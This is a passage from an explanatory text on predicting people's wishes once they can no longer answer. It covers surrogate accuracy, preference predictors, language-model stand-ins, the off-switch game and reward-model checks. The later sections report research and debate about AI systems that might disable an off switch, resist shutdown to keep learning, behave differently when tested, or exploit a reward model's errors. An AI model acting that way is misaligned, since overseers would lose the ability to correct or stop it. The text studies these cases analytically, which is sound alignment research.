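| A clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| A procedure to remove the clot or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| A standard clinical trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |

In all three cases, the surrogates would have been more accurate if they had known what most patients wanted and predicted that, instead of using what they knew about the patient.

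Researchers often correct for easy questions with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the first scenario, 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates chose the drug. If the two groups had answered at random in those proportions, they would have agreed 95.1% of the time. They actually agreed 96% of the time, which gives a kappa of only 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Only five of the 200 patients refused the drug, and only one of their surrogates predicted the refusal.

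### How steady the patients' own answers are

A surrogate who remembered exactly what a patient wanted last year would still be wrong if the patient had since changed her mind. Reviews of how often this happens seem to disagree. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found 24 studies with usable figures, and in 17 of them more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Decisions to refuse a treatment were generally more stable than decisions to accept one. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 newer studies covering 5,711 patients. In 10 of those studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences.

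The reviews disagree partly because they counted different things. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable if she changed her answer at least once during a study. If 10% of patients change their answer between one interview and the next, 10% will have changed at least once after two interviews and 47% (1 − 0.9⁶) after seven, although any two consecutive answers still match 90% of the time.

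The data fit this explanation fairly well. Among the 15 better studies, the share of patients who changed their answers rose by about 7 percentage points with each extra interview, while the length of the study made no clear difference. Murali and colleagues take this to mean that preferences fluctuate quickly. It could also reflect random error in the answers, which is hard to separate from a change of view, as in the kidney study described earlier.

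Either way, the instability limits how accurate any predictor can be. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) cites Scott Kim's suggestion that surrogates may already be about as accurate as anyone can be. If patients repeat their own answers only 75% or 80% of the time, a surrogate who is right 68% of the time cannot improve by the full remaining 32 percentage points.

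### Predicting from other people's answers

Since the most common answer does so well, a survey might predict a patient's wishes in place of a surrogate. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler tested this by taking a simple rule from surveys of the American public and applying it to scenarios from the earlier studies. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and that she doesn't want it otherwise.

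The rule was right in 78.5% of cases without using any information about the patient. Surrogates, who had often known the patient for decades, were right in 78.4% of the same cases. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because the scenarios the rule could handle were easier. Many scenarios gave no odds of recovery, so Shalowitz and colleagues had to decide how to read words such as "unlikely", which makes the test less strict.

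The rule and surrogates make mistakes about different people, though. In one national survey of 1,311 adults, 75% said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule predicts refusal for everyone in that state, so it is wrong about every patient who would want to be kept alive, including those who have repeatedly told their families so. A surrogate makes mistakes too, but he can at least learn that his sister would want to be kept alive.

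In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version, the patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, attitudes, experiences and the treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would compare an incapacitated patient with these people and estimate the probability that the patient would want each treatment. For instance, it might estimate that 90% of similar patients would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia if they had severe Alzheimer's disease. More detailed groups would help to identify some minorities, but the model would still be wrong about a patient whose preferences differ from those of people with similar recorded characteristics.

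*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had served as surrogates. Of these, 21 supported using a predictor of patients' preferences, though many thought that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine decisions. The other five would not use it because they based decisions on what was best for the patient. Some interviewees feared that hospitals might use it to deny expensive care.

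### A predictor built on one person's own words

Earp and colleagues describe S, a 26-year-old woman who has been in a vegetative state for six months. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A population model might predict that most young women like her would refuse it. Earp and colleagues propose a personalised predictor that would use evidence about S herself.

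The predictor would start as an ordinary language model. Developers would then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of text, in this case text by or about the patient. Possible sources include:

- emails, blog posts, social media activity, purchases and medical records
- her answers to questions about hypothetical treatments, collected while she was well
- her choices in experiments or games designed to reveal what she cares about
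- answers from her friends and relatives, collected after she fell ill

Developers could give the medical material more influence by training on it more times than on, say, her shopping history. The predictor would predict which treatment she would want, how she would want others to make the decision, and how certain and strong those preferences were. Predicting how she would want the decision made matters because some patients would rather spare their families the decision, while others want them to make it.

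In 2024 nobody had tested such a system. The first result came from a related prototype by Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and colleagues, which used other machine-learning methods. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, report that its best average accuracy was 70.6%. Starke and Jox had been among the critics of the language-model version. They compared their result with typical estimates of surrogates' accuracy from other studies, but such figures depend heavily on the questions, as the stroke scenarios show. It would be fairer to have surrogates, the prototype and a simple majority rule predict the same patients' answers to the same questions.

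Rid and Wendler also co-wrote both papers on the personalised predictor, so they are defending a line of work they started. Several of the authors are building a prototype.

### Whether a correct prediction respects the patient

Some philosophers object that a decision can match what a patient would have chosen and still fail to respect her autonomy. They argue that respecting it requires deciding on the basis of her own reasons, not what other people her age usually do. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) calls this a key limitation of population-based predictors.

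Earp and colleagues reply that a personalised predictor would use the patient's own words. They answer the further objection that a machine cannot appreciate her reasons by arguing that people don't require this of surrogates. If a brother correctly reports what his sister told him, few would say he fails to respect her because he doesn't understand why she said it. A predictor might even show its evidence, such as an email a man wrote after a friend's father had a stroke, saying he would never want to live like that. His family could then judge whether he meant it.

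The reply works only if the patient's own words determine the prediction. Starke and Jox worry that a fine-tuned model might rely instead on what it learned from other people's text, so that its answer about S would be a population average that looked personal. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem that experiments will have to settle. One test would be to remove the patient's text and see whether the predictions change.

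Jakob Mainz raises a different objection, that a patient may care how others work out her preferences. She might not want anyone to infer her views on life support from her social media posts. Letting people opt in while they are well could address this, but it is too late for S to do so. Earp and colleagues list the remaining options, including relying on a relative's consent or using only public material, but do not choose between them.

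Ben Schwan asks what the predictor should predict. Suppose a man needs medicine through a drip and would have refused it because he was terrified of needles. If doctors follow a prediction of his actual choice, he gets no medicine. In 2026 Earp and colleagues agreed with Schwan that the aim should be treatment that fits his deeper values, so he should get the drip. This is plausible, but it makes the predictor harder to test. The accuracy studies compare predictions with what patients say they would choose, so a system that scores well will also predict refusals caused by fears like this man's.

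### Language-model stand-ins

Other researchers have built stand-ins for people who can still be asked, so the stand-ins are much easier to check. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues describe stand-ins for 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. The researchers then gave a language model the transcript and asked it to answer survey questions as that person would. Park later co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people, so he now has a commercial interest in this method.

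On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the stand-ins gave the same answers as the people they represented about 69% of the time. When the people answered the questions again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time. The stand-ins' agreement rate was therefore 85% of the people's retest consistency.

The ratio matters because raw accuracy alone doesn't show how much room a stand-in has to improve. Suppose that stand-ins for Ana and Ben are each right 69% of the time. Ana gives the same answer twice on 95% of questions, so her stand-in has a ratio of 73% and could in principle learn much more. Ben repeats only 70% of his answers, so his stand-in has a ratio of 99% and predicts his first answers almost as well as his own second answers do.

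But a stand-in can have a high ratio without containing much information about its person. Suppose 80% of people answer yes to a question and people repeat their answers 90% of the time. A stand-in that predicts yes for everyone has a ratio of 80/90, or 89%.

A stand-in's score can exceed 100% when its accuracy is divided by how often a person's own answers match each other. Suppose a woman chooses option A 80% of the time when asked. Two of her answers match only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a stand-in that always says A matches her 80% of the time, so it scores about 118%.

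| What answers for the person | Matches the person | Person matches herself | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park's stand-ins, built from interviews | 69% | 81% | 85% |
| "Yes" for everyone (invented example) | 80% | 90% | 89% |
| Always the woman's usual answer (invented example) | 80% | 68% | 118% |

A stand-in therefore needs to be compared with a baseline that has less information about the person. Park and colleagues tested stand-ins given only basic facts, such as age, gender and political views, and these had a ratio of about 71%. Using interviews raised the ratio by 14 points, which is good evidence that the interviews added information about the individual. But the interviews were also a far richer record than most people leave behind.

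Park's 85% is a ratio, the model's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers, while the 68% for surrogates is a raw accuracy. In 2026 Earp and colleagues wrote that a medical predictor with something like 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates. But if patients repeated their answers to medical questions 80% of the time, a ratio of 85% would mean a raw accuracy of 68%, the same as for surrogates. The raw figures aren't directly comparable either, because Park's survey questions often had more than two possible answers. His result shows that an interview can reveal a lot about a person, but not that a stand-in would predict whether a patient wants a ventilator better than her husband would.

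### Where the stand-ins fail

A larger project at Columbia University had less favourable results. In 2025, Olivier Toubia and colleagues collected answers to about 500 questions from 2,058 Americans to build a stand-in for each person. On repeated questions, the stand-ins' accuracy was also fairly close to the rate at which people repeated their own answers. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Tianyi Peng, Toubia and colleagues tested this kind of stand-in in 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes. The correlation between the stand-ins' answers and people's own averaged only about 0.2.

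A predictor can have high accuracy but a low correlation with patients' answers. In the stroke study, surrogates matched patients on the clot-dissolving drug 96% of the time, but the correlation between their answers was only 0.18. A predictor can be accurate by knowing what people generally want, but a high correlation requires telling patients apart, and someone with unusual wishes needs a predictor that can do that.

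In the mega-study, detailed personal information helped the stand-ins rank people, but did little to improve predictions of their exact answers. The stand-ins also did better for people who were more educated, richer or politically moderate. If the same pattern held in medicine, predictions would be worse for patients whose views were further from the centre, who are also the patients a survey average helps least.

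The stand-ins' answers varied less than people's did. If the heating company described earlier replaced its customers with stand-ins whose answers had a standard deviation of 1°C instead of 2°C, the share who like a home warmer than 24°C would fall from about 1 in 44 to about 1 in 30,000, even if the average were exactly right. Model collapse has a similar effect on extreme preferences, but stand-ins can cause it in the first round, before anyone retrains a model.

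A stand-in's answers, like the labels a system generates for itself, are not new evidence from the person. If a developer stored them with the person's real answers without marking which were which, the person's record would look longer and more certain than it is.

### Tests on people who could still answer

Surrogates, survey-based predictors and language-model stand-ins all extend a record to questions it doesn't cover. Researchers have tested all three on people who could still answer, because they needed those answers to check the predictions. The accuracy figures apply to incapacitated or dead people only if such people are as predictable as the participants, and there are reasons to doubt that they are.

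Shalowitz and colleagues point out that surrogates may reason less well in real decisions than in research interviews, because they are grieving and have to take in complicated medical facts, so the 68% accuracy figure may be too high. The patients' answers used to score surrogates are also uncertain, since what people say about an imagined coma may differ from what they would choose if it happened. A prediction would be most useful for patients who never discussed their wishes, but they may have left the least on record.

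Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are about to lose the capacity to decide. Researchers would predict the patients' answers from older data, then compare those predictions with what the patients say shortly before losing capacity and again if they recover. This would test predictions across a real gap in time and decline in health. It would not show what patients wanted while they were unconscious, and the illness may have changed those who recover.

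### Defining the answer as what someone would conclude

After someone has died, it may not be clear what a correct prediction would be. The previous section gave no figure for the position that a system should follow what people would endorse on reflection, because nobody had specified what that reflection would involve. In 2012 Paul Christiano, who later led the backflip experiment, wrote a specification in the essay *A Formalization of Indirect Normativity*. Indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means giving a system a procedure for working out its goals instead of the goals themselves.

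The proposal has roughly four steps:

1. Record a large amount of data about a person, such as measurements of her brain, and define a mathematical model of her from the simplest explanations that fit the data.
2. Describe an imaginary setting in which this model has unlimited time and computing power, and can consult copies of itself and other people.
3. Define the system's goal as whatever the model finally writes down after thinking about what matters.
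4. Have the system act on its best estimate of that conclusion.

The imaginary deliberation would be far too long for any computer to run, so the system has to estimate the result, as a mathematician can estimate a sum without adding every term. If the system is confident that the person would end up opposing torture, it can act on that even if it cannot yet predict her views on harder questions. The definition also stays the same after she dies, because it refers to a fixed record and a fixed setting.

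This relies on three assumptions. The mathematical model has to behave like the person in conditions unlike anything in the record, the deliberation has to reach a conclusion she would trust, and the system has to estimate the outcome well. The first may be the hardest. Many models fit any finite record, as with the two tea drinkers, and the record contains nothing like a person alone with an unlimited computer for the equivalent of a million years. In 2016 Christiano himself argued that the simplest explanations of the data might include strange ones. A short program could simulate a world whose inhabitants realise that someone is using their predictions, answer correctly for a while, and then give false answers that suit them.

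The second assumption is also doubtful. Someone who thinks alone for that long might become obsessive, or reach a different conclusion depending on which question she considered first. Christiano did not consider the proposal an adequate solution. It does make the choice of ideal conditions explicit, so people can argue about them. But nobody can carry out the deliberation, so no observation could show that the system had estimated her conclusion wrongly, whether or not she is still alive.

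### Storing the mind as well as the answers

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman discuss a more literal kind of consultation. They argue that if AI systems become as capable as people at all relevant tasks, an institution could preserve a detailed set of values and pursue it for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. It could store a written statement of the values together with digital minds that understand it. These might be AI systems or emulations, which are computer models detailed enough to reproduce how a particular brain works. If the statement didn't cover a question, the institution could start a stored mind, explain the situation and ask. It could then reset the mind so that answering did not gradually change its values.

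Error correction would keep the stored copy intact. The simplest method is to keep several copies, compare them regularly and repair any that differ from the majority. If each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of changing between checks, the chance that at least two of three copies are wrong at a given bit is about 3 in a trillion. With five copies, the chance of a wrong majority falls to about 1 in 100,000 trillion. Practical codes achieve similar protection with less storage. The calculation assumes that copies fail independently, so it does not cover a war that destroys them all or an administrator who edits every copy identically.

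Finnveden and colleagues therefore also need political assumptions. The institution would have to stay in control, resist attack and keep its own AI systems loyal to the stored values. They do not assume the values would be good, and the same methods could preserve a dictator's wishes.

Perfect storage prevents one of the five events that people call degradation, the loss or corruption of the record. It does not correct mistakes made in creating the stored mind. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but the obvious way to check an emulation would be to compare its answers with those of the person it copies, which is possible only while that person is alive. Perfect storage would also preserve any error that the comparison missed.

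Resetting the mind also prevents it from learning. An emulation of a woman who died in 2030 would know nothing about the world of 2500, so someone would have to brief her. If people partly construct their preferences while answering, the person who wrote the briefing would influence her answers. An institution could start several copies, brief them differently and see whether they agreed. Agreement would suggest that the answer came from her rather than the briefing, though it would also occur if every copy shared the same flaw.

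A faithful emulation might also be a person. The institution would then be asking someone who can answer for herself, and the original woman's agreement to be stored might not give the institution the right to wake the emulation for one question and then erase the conversation.

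## Deciding and checking when no one can answer

No institution can yet store a mind and consult it, so a system whose people are gone has to act on an uncertain value model or do nothing. Suppose an action is worth +10 if people hold value A and −20 if they hold value B, and holding back is worth 0. Based on the record, there is an 80% chance that they hold A. Acting is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If someone could first say for certain which value people hold, the system would act only if it was A, and its average result would be 0.8 × 10 = 8. The system therefore does worse by 4 on average when no one can answer.

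An imperfect answer adds less. If the person is right 80% of the time, the system should act when she says A and hold back when she says B. This policy is worth 5.6 on average (0.64 × 10 − 0.04 × 20), so asking adds 1.6.

| Chance of A | Best choice without asking | Its average value | Average value after a perfect answer | Cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Hold back | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Two-thirds | Either | 0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
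| 80% | Act | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 95% | Act | 8.5 | 9.5 | 1 |
| 99% | Act | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 |

The system loses most from not getting an answer when acting and holding back look equally good. But it calculates this loss from its own probabilities. If it gives A a 99% chance when the evidence justifies only 50%, it will act and lose 5 on average, while calculating that an answer would have added only 0.2.

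Craig Boutilier and colleagues have used minimax regret, a rule that needs no probabilities, for preference elicitation. The regret of a choice is how far it falls short of the best choice for what people really want. The rule picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest. Acting has a regret of 20 if people hold B, and holding back has a regret of 10 if they hold A, so the system holds back.

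Averaging weights each mistake by its probability, while minimax regret uses only its size. Under minimax regret, the system would hold back even if A had a 99% chance, but it would never fall short of the best choice by more than 10. This guarantee doesn't depend on probabilities that may come from the designers' assumptions, as the tea drinker's 95% did. Minimax regret doesn't always favor caution, though. If acting were worth 25 under A, holding back would have the larger regret, and the system would act even if A had only a 1% chance.

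In elicitation, each answer rules out some possibilities and so reduces the largest possible regret, and the system can stop asking once that regret is small enough. This works badly when answers are unreliable. The traveller's three answers make the train 98.5% likely but don't rule out the plane. A system using minimax regret would therefore never buy her a ticket, although buying one is worth 0.85 on average. Designers could tell the system to ignore possibilities with a probability below, say, 2%, but then its decision would depend on probabilities again.

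### Why a system would leave its off switch alone

A system can also have a reason to let people stop it, because their answers are useful to it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to let it go ahead or switch it off.

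In the example above, a person who knows what she wants lets the robot act under A and stops it under B. Waiting is then worth 8, as much as a perfect answer, so the robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone. For an action of uncertain value U, the general formula is

gain from waiting = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}

The first term is the gain over switching off (10 × 0.8 = 8), and the second is the gain over acting at once (20 × 0.2 = 4). The gain from waiting is the smaller of the two, because the robot compares waiting with its best alternative. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the action could turn out either good or bad.

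This assumes that the person decides well. If she makes the right decision with probability q, waiting is worth 12q − 4, which beats acting only if q is above two-thirds. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the person's judgement is imperfect, a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain what she wants.

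Whether an AI defers to a person also depends on what each of them knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models cases where each may have information the other lacks. The AI always has a reason to defer if the person knows everything it knows, but no reason to if it knows everything the person knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the person more information can make the AI defer less.

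Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a response that comes from chance instead of a person. If a random device lets the robot go ahead with probability p, waiting is worth 4p, which is never more than the 4 from acting at once. An empty room is similar. If the robot goes ahead when nobody objects, waiting achieves the same as acting, and if it needs permission, waiting achieves nothing. Silence from an empty room is not evidence about what anyone wants, so a robot that maximises its average result has no reason to wait.

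Waiting can still be worthwhile if the owner may return. Suppose the opportunity disappears unless she returns in time to give a perfect answer. Waiting is then worth 8 times the probability that she does, and acting is worth 4, so waiting is better if that probability is above 50%. The robot should probably wait for an owner who is at lunch, but by this calculation it has no reason to wait for one who has died.

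Designers can't avoid this problem simply by making the robot less certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that exaggerated uncertainty makes a robot more likely to defer but less useful, and that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence.

### When there is nothing left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that such a system defers to people only while it has something to learn from them. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection and prints a short exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, co-author of the off-switch paper and founder of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

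In the post's example, an AI system considers three goals equally likely: people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch, which is strong evidence against blue. The system could now pick one of the other two goals or split its effort evenly between them, but either plan achieves only half the possible value on average. Letting people switch it off and pursue their own aims is better if they would achieve more than half of the possible value.

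Yudkowsky points out that the system could instead resist being switched off, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal. If it can do so safely, this scores higher than letting people take over. But if people want none of the three things, the system ends up confidently making something nobody wanted.

Russell replies that a properly designed system would start with a very wide range of possible goals and narrow it gradually. While it could still learn, it would act cautiously and ask permission. It would ignore the off switch to keep observing only if doing so were guaranteed to be harmless. It could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given the true goal zero probability at the start. If the closest goal it could learn were 0.1% off, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible value, probably far more than they could achieve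 unaided.

Yudkowsky answers that a system stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He adds that the system can foresee that point and protect itself in advance. He believes any learning rule people can currently state would by then have an average goal far from what people really value.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the dispute depends on whether the system could end up with a wrong model that nothing can correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that this could happen, because wrong assumptions about how people choose can survive unlimited evidence, but the theorem doesn't show that the result would be disastrous. Russell's 99.9% figure is reassuring only if "0.1% off" refers to the results of pursuing the goal, because a reward model can agree with people on nearly every stored comparison and still lead to bad results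 when a policy is trained hard to maximize its score.

The two sides agree on one point. Russell says that if no further information were possible, the system could simply maximise its average estimate of what people want. The off-switch paper notes the same thing about uncertainty that a system cannot reduce. When people die, a system may reach this point at once, however little it has learned, because nobody is left to teach it. A robot with three answers from people then follows the same rule as one with three million. The answers still determine the average, but the robot's uncertainty no longer affects what it does.

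Without people there is also no conflict over the switch, but nobody can correct the average. Other evidence may remain, such as unread letters or the way someone arranged a room. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues caution that their result assumes the person's decision is the only source of information. If there are other sources, a robot may disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide. The same reasoning suggests that a robot whose owner has died should read the letters before clearing the house.

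*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) tries to make a system accept correction without relying on its uncertainty about what people want. It gives the system a small set of goals and proves that they are enough to achieve this in a version of the off-switch game. The switch could then keep working after the system had nothing left to learn. After an owner's death, this would help only if someone else had the authority to press the switch and knew enough about her wishes to decide when to do so.

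### Caution where the record is thin

A system that maximises its average estimate can be reckless about things the record doesn't cover. To address this, *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) proposes treating a designer's reward function as evidence of what she wants, not as the goal itself. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, the method assumes that designers tend to choose reward functions that produce good behaviour in the training environment. A designer's choice therefore reveals a lot about what she wants in that environment, but little about what she wants when something missing from it appears.

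The 2017 paper tests this in Lavaland, a grid of dirt, grass and lava squares with a target to reach. Alice, the designer, wants her robot to reach the target quickly while avoiding grass and lava. She writes a reward function that works well on training maps without lava, but the robot then has to cross maps with lava.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the direct route takes four steps and crosses one lava square, a detour takes eight steps, and each step reduces the reward by 1. The robot learned nothing in training about the reward for crossing lava, so it considers three values equally likely.

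| Value of the lava square | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +10 | +6 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −14 | −8 |

A robot that maximises the average crosses the lava despite being correctly uncertain about it, while one that maximises the worst case takes the detour. In the paper's tests, robots that combined this uncertainty with cautious planning avoided the lava, even when Alice had given them no way to label a square as lava and they had to work from raw observations.

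*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to plan cautiously, including maximising the worst-case reward and comparing each state with a baseline. A common baseline matters because rewards learned from choices have no natural zero. If we subtract 100 from both routes in the +10 row, the direct route still scores higher in that row by the same margin. But that row is now the worst case for both routes, with −94 for the direct route and −108 for the other, so a robot that maximises the worst-case reward crosses the lava.

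Caution also makes the robot keep avoiding harmless things, such as a new carpet that it takes four extra steps to go around on every trip. While Alice is there, the robot could ask her once whether it can cross the carpet. After she has gone, the detours continue, and there may be more of them as the surroundings become less like the ones she designed for. Caution is still sensible when a mistake would be irreversible, but it doesn't help the robot learn which unfamiliar things people would have liked.

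### Could a predicted committee replace a real one?

Sophie Bridgers and Charlie Steiner debated online whether good predictions could supply that information. Bridgers was writing for the team behind "Human-AI Complementarity", an essay which argues that people will have to keep confirming that AI systems act in line with human values, especially in completely new situations.

Bridgers and Steiner agree that people are the source of information about human values and that someone's immediate answer can be a poor guide to those values. Bridgers would improve the conditions under which people answer. For example, carefully chosen people could discuss a series of questions, and an AI system could draft principles from their answers. The people could then criticise the draft while the system pointed out inconsistencies. Steiner doubts that this would produce one correct answer, because people's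 conclusions depend on what they happen to have read and how others present the arguments. He would rather have a system learn an account of human values that allows for inconsistency and disagreement.

Steiner and Bridgers differ most over whether people have to stay involved. Steiner argues that a committee reviewing an AI system's proposal is a physical system, so a good enough predictor could work out the committee's verdict and use it as feedback. If the prediction is accurate, he argues, the committee doesn't need to meet. Bridgers asks how anyone would know that the prediction is accurate. She accepts that people could do less once tests had shown this, but expects some monitoring to remain necessary because values change and systems may drift. She also warns that a capable system might behave differently in use than in tests.

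Steiner's conclusion follows if the prediction is accurate, but checking its accuracy requires real verdicts. A predictor that matches a real committee on 100 out of 100 proposals could still have a true error rate of about 3%. That rate would be acceptable for an action like the one at the start of this section, but not for one where a mistake does more than about 32 times as much harm as a success does good. The test also covers only proposals similar to those 100. The language-model stand-ins described earlier fall well short of this standard.

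Bridgers is therefore right that testing needs people, but a developer could run the test while the committee still existed and go on using the predictor afterwards for similar proposals. The argument from change gives a stronger reason to keep people involved. Steiner's predictor takes the date into account, so in principle it could forecast how the members' views would develop, but success in predicting this year's verdicts is weak evidence that it can predict verdicts ten years ahead. If the members have died, there is no present verdict to predict unless someone specifies what they would have experienced and learned had they lived.

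Drift in the system is a weaker reason, at least while the old questions and answers survive, because a developer can rerun the questions and check whether the system's predictions have become worse. This test would miss drift that appears only on new questions, or in a system that can detect when it is being tested.

Steiner adds that a real committee is easier to manipulate than one that exists only inside the system's calculations. A biased briefing could mislead real members, but a system that searches for proposals its predicted committee will approve can exploit the predictor's mistakes, as a policy exploits a reward model's. If the predictor wrongly approves 1% of bad proposals and the search tries 1,000 bad ones, about ten will pass, and a real committee could at least review those.

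### Whether alignment needs conversation

LaCroix (2024) argues in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment, but doesn't claim that it is sufficient. If this is right, predicting people's verdicts without being able to talk to them would not be enough to keep a system robustly aligned with them.

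LaCroix compares alignment to hiring someone to act for you, and concludes from economists' work on such arrangements that they go wrong basically because one side has information the other lacks. In the economists' model, an employer who knew everything the employee knew could write a contract that fully controlled the employee, even if their aims differed. Two people with identical aims can still fail if they don't share information. If one person picks a number and both win a prize when the other guesses it, they will usually lose unless they can communicate. LaCroix argues that complex cases require language because it can convey information as precisely as the speaker likes.

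LaCroix also argues that fixed objectives are too rigid. Early AI programs failed partly because programmers had to write a rule for every situation, and today's systems learn their behaviour but still have fixed objectives. Learning objectives from people's behaviour doesn't solve this, because many aims can explain the same behaviour. Asking people is faster and lets a system follow their values as they change.

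These arguments show that language is extremely useful, but not that it is necessary. It may be the best way we know to transfer complicated information without being the only way. LaCroix allows for this by also making the weaker claim that language is highly valuable for alignment.

Even the stronger claim would not rule out serving someone who has died, because a will is linguistic communication too. LaCroix notes that language lets people pass on knowledge across generations and report events from other times and places. But after someone dies, no one can ask her what an unclear sentence meant, or whether she would still write it. Someone who expects to become unreachable therefore has good reason to leave explanations as well as choices. A booking system can use the explanation "I take the train because planes make me ill" to decide what to do about a ferry, but it can't decide that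 from a record of three train tickets.

### Checks that need no new answers

A developer can still test a value model after people stop answering by comparing its predictions with old answers kept out of the fitting. The developer can also fit several models to the same record and look for disagreement, or reword replies without changing their meaning and look for verdicts that flip. The table shows how well each check detects each of the five events that people call degradation.

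| What happened | Old answers kept aside | Disagreement among models | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone deleted or corrupted the record | Sometimes, if the answers kept aside are undamaged and a refitted model predicts them worse | No | No |
| Fitting discarded detail | Partly, if another model predicts them better | No, if every model discards the same detail | No |
| The model errs on new cases | Only on cases like the old ones | Yes, where the models make different errors | Yes, where a verdict flips |
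| Nobody asked further questions | Partly, by comparing models fitted to half the record and to all of it | Partly, by showing where an answer might have helped | No |
| The people changed | Only changes before the answers stopped | No | No |

If a developer sets aside 1,000 answers and a model predicts about 80% of them correctly, the margin of error on that accuracy is roughly 2.5 percentage points either way. The answers gradually become a less reliable test if the developer keeps using them to choose between models. If 100 equally good models make independent errors, the highest-scoring one will score about 3 points too high by luck.

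Which answers the developer holds out for testing also matters. A random sample tests the model only on familiar cases. Holding out every answer on one topic tests it on an unfamiliar topic, and holding out the latest answers can reveal whether people were already changing before they became unreachable.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) compared four reward models with stored human judgements on 2,312 pairs of replies about harmlessness. One model, which had top results on a standard benchmark, matched the stored judgements on only 61.9% of the pairs. The model may have rated these replies badly, or the human judgements may have been inconsistent. Repeated answers from the same people would help to tell which, but only if someone collected them at the time.

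Developers can measure disagreement among models even on cases for which the record contains no answers, so they can still use it to decide when the system should hold back after people have gone. But models fitted to the same record often share errors. If longer answers were always better in the record, for example, every model may rate an absurdly long answer as excellent. Suppose each model's score contains a shared error with a standard deviation of 1 and an individual error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The typical total error is about 1.12, but the spread among the scores is only about 0.5 because the shared error moves them all by the same amount.

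Models can also agree because they all lack the same ability. Single-score models, for example, would agree perfectly but wrongly about the three replies that beat one another in a circle.

For the rewording check, the 2026 study started with pairs on which a reward model agreed with the stored human judgement. It found the words that most affected the scores and had GPT-4o, a commercial language model, replace them with words of similar meaning. It repeated this until the reward model's verdict flipped, up to 15 times. Depending on the reward model, 31% to 53% of the harmlessness pairs flipped. If people's preference stays the same when the wording changes, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, even if nobody knows which.

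These percentages don't show how often ordinary rewording would change a verdict, because the study searched for rewordings that would change it. They also depend on GPT-4o having preserved the meaning. Another test flipped the verdict on 27% to 76% of the pairs by adding a warning to the better reply and an endorsement to the worse one. That is weaker evidence of error, since a reader might reasonably take a warning seriously. A model can also pass every such test and still be wrong, for example by always picking the plane, however the options are worded and whatever the traveller wanted.

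The study fixed some of these errors with a small correction trained on reworded pairs, using the original human judgements as labels. On other harmlessness pairs that GPT-4o's rewording had flipped, the correction restored the right verdict in 21% to 65% of cases, and it kept 85% to 98% of the verdicts that had been right on the original wording. The study also trained a detector to recognise flipped pairs. For one reward model, it was about 95% accurate, but only 72.5% accurate when Claude did the rewording, so it had probably learned something about GPT-4o's style as well as the reward model's weaknesses.
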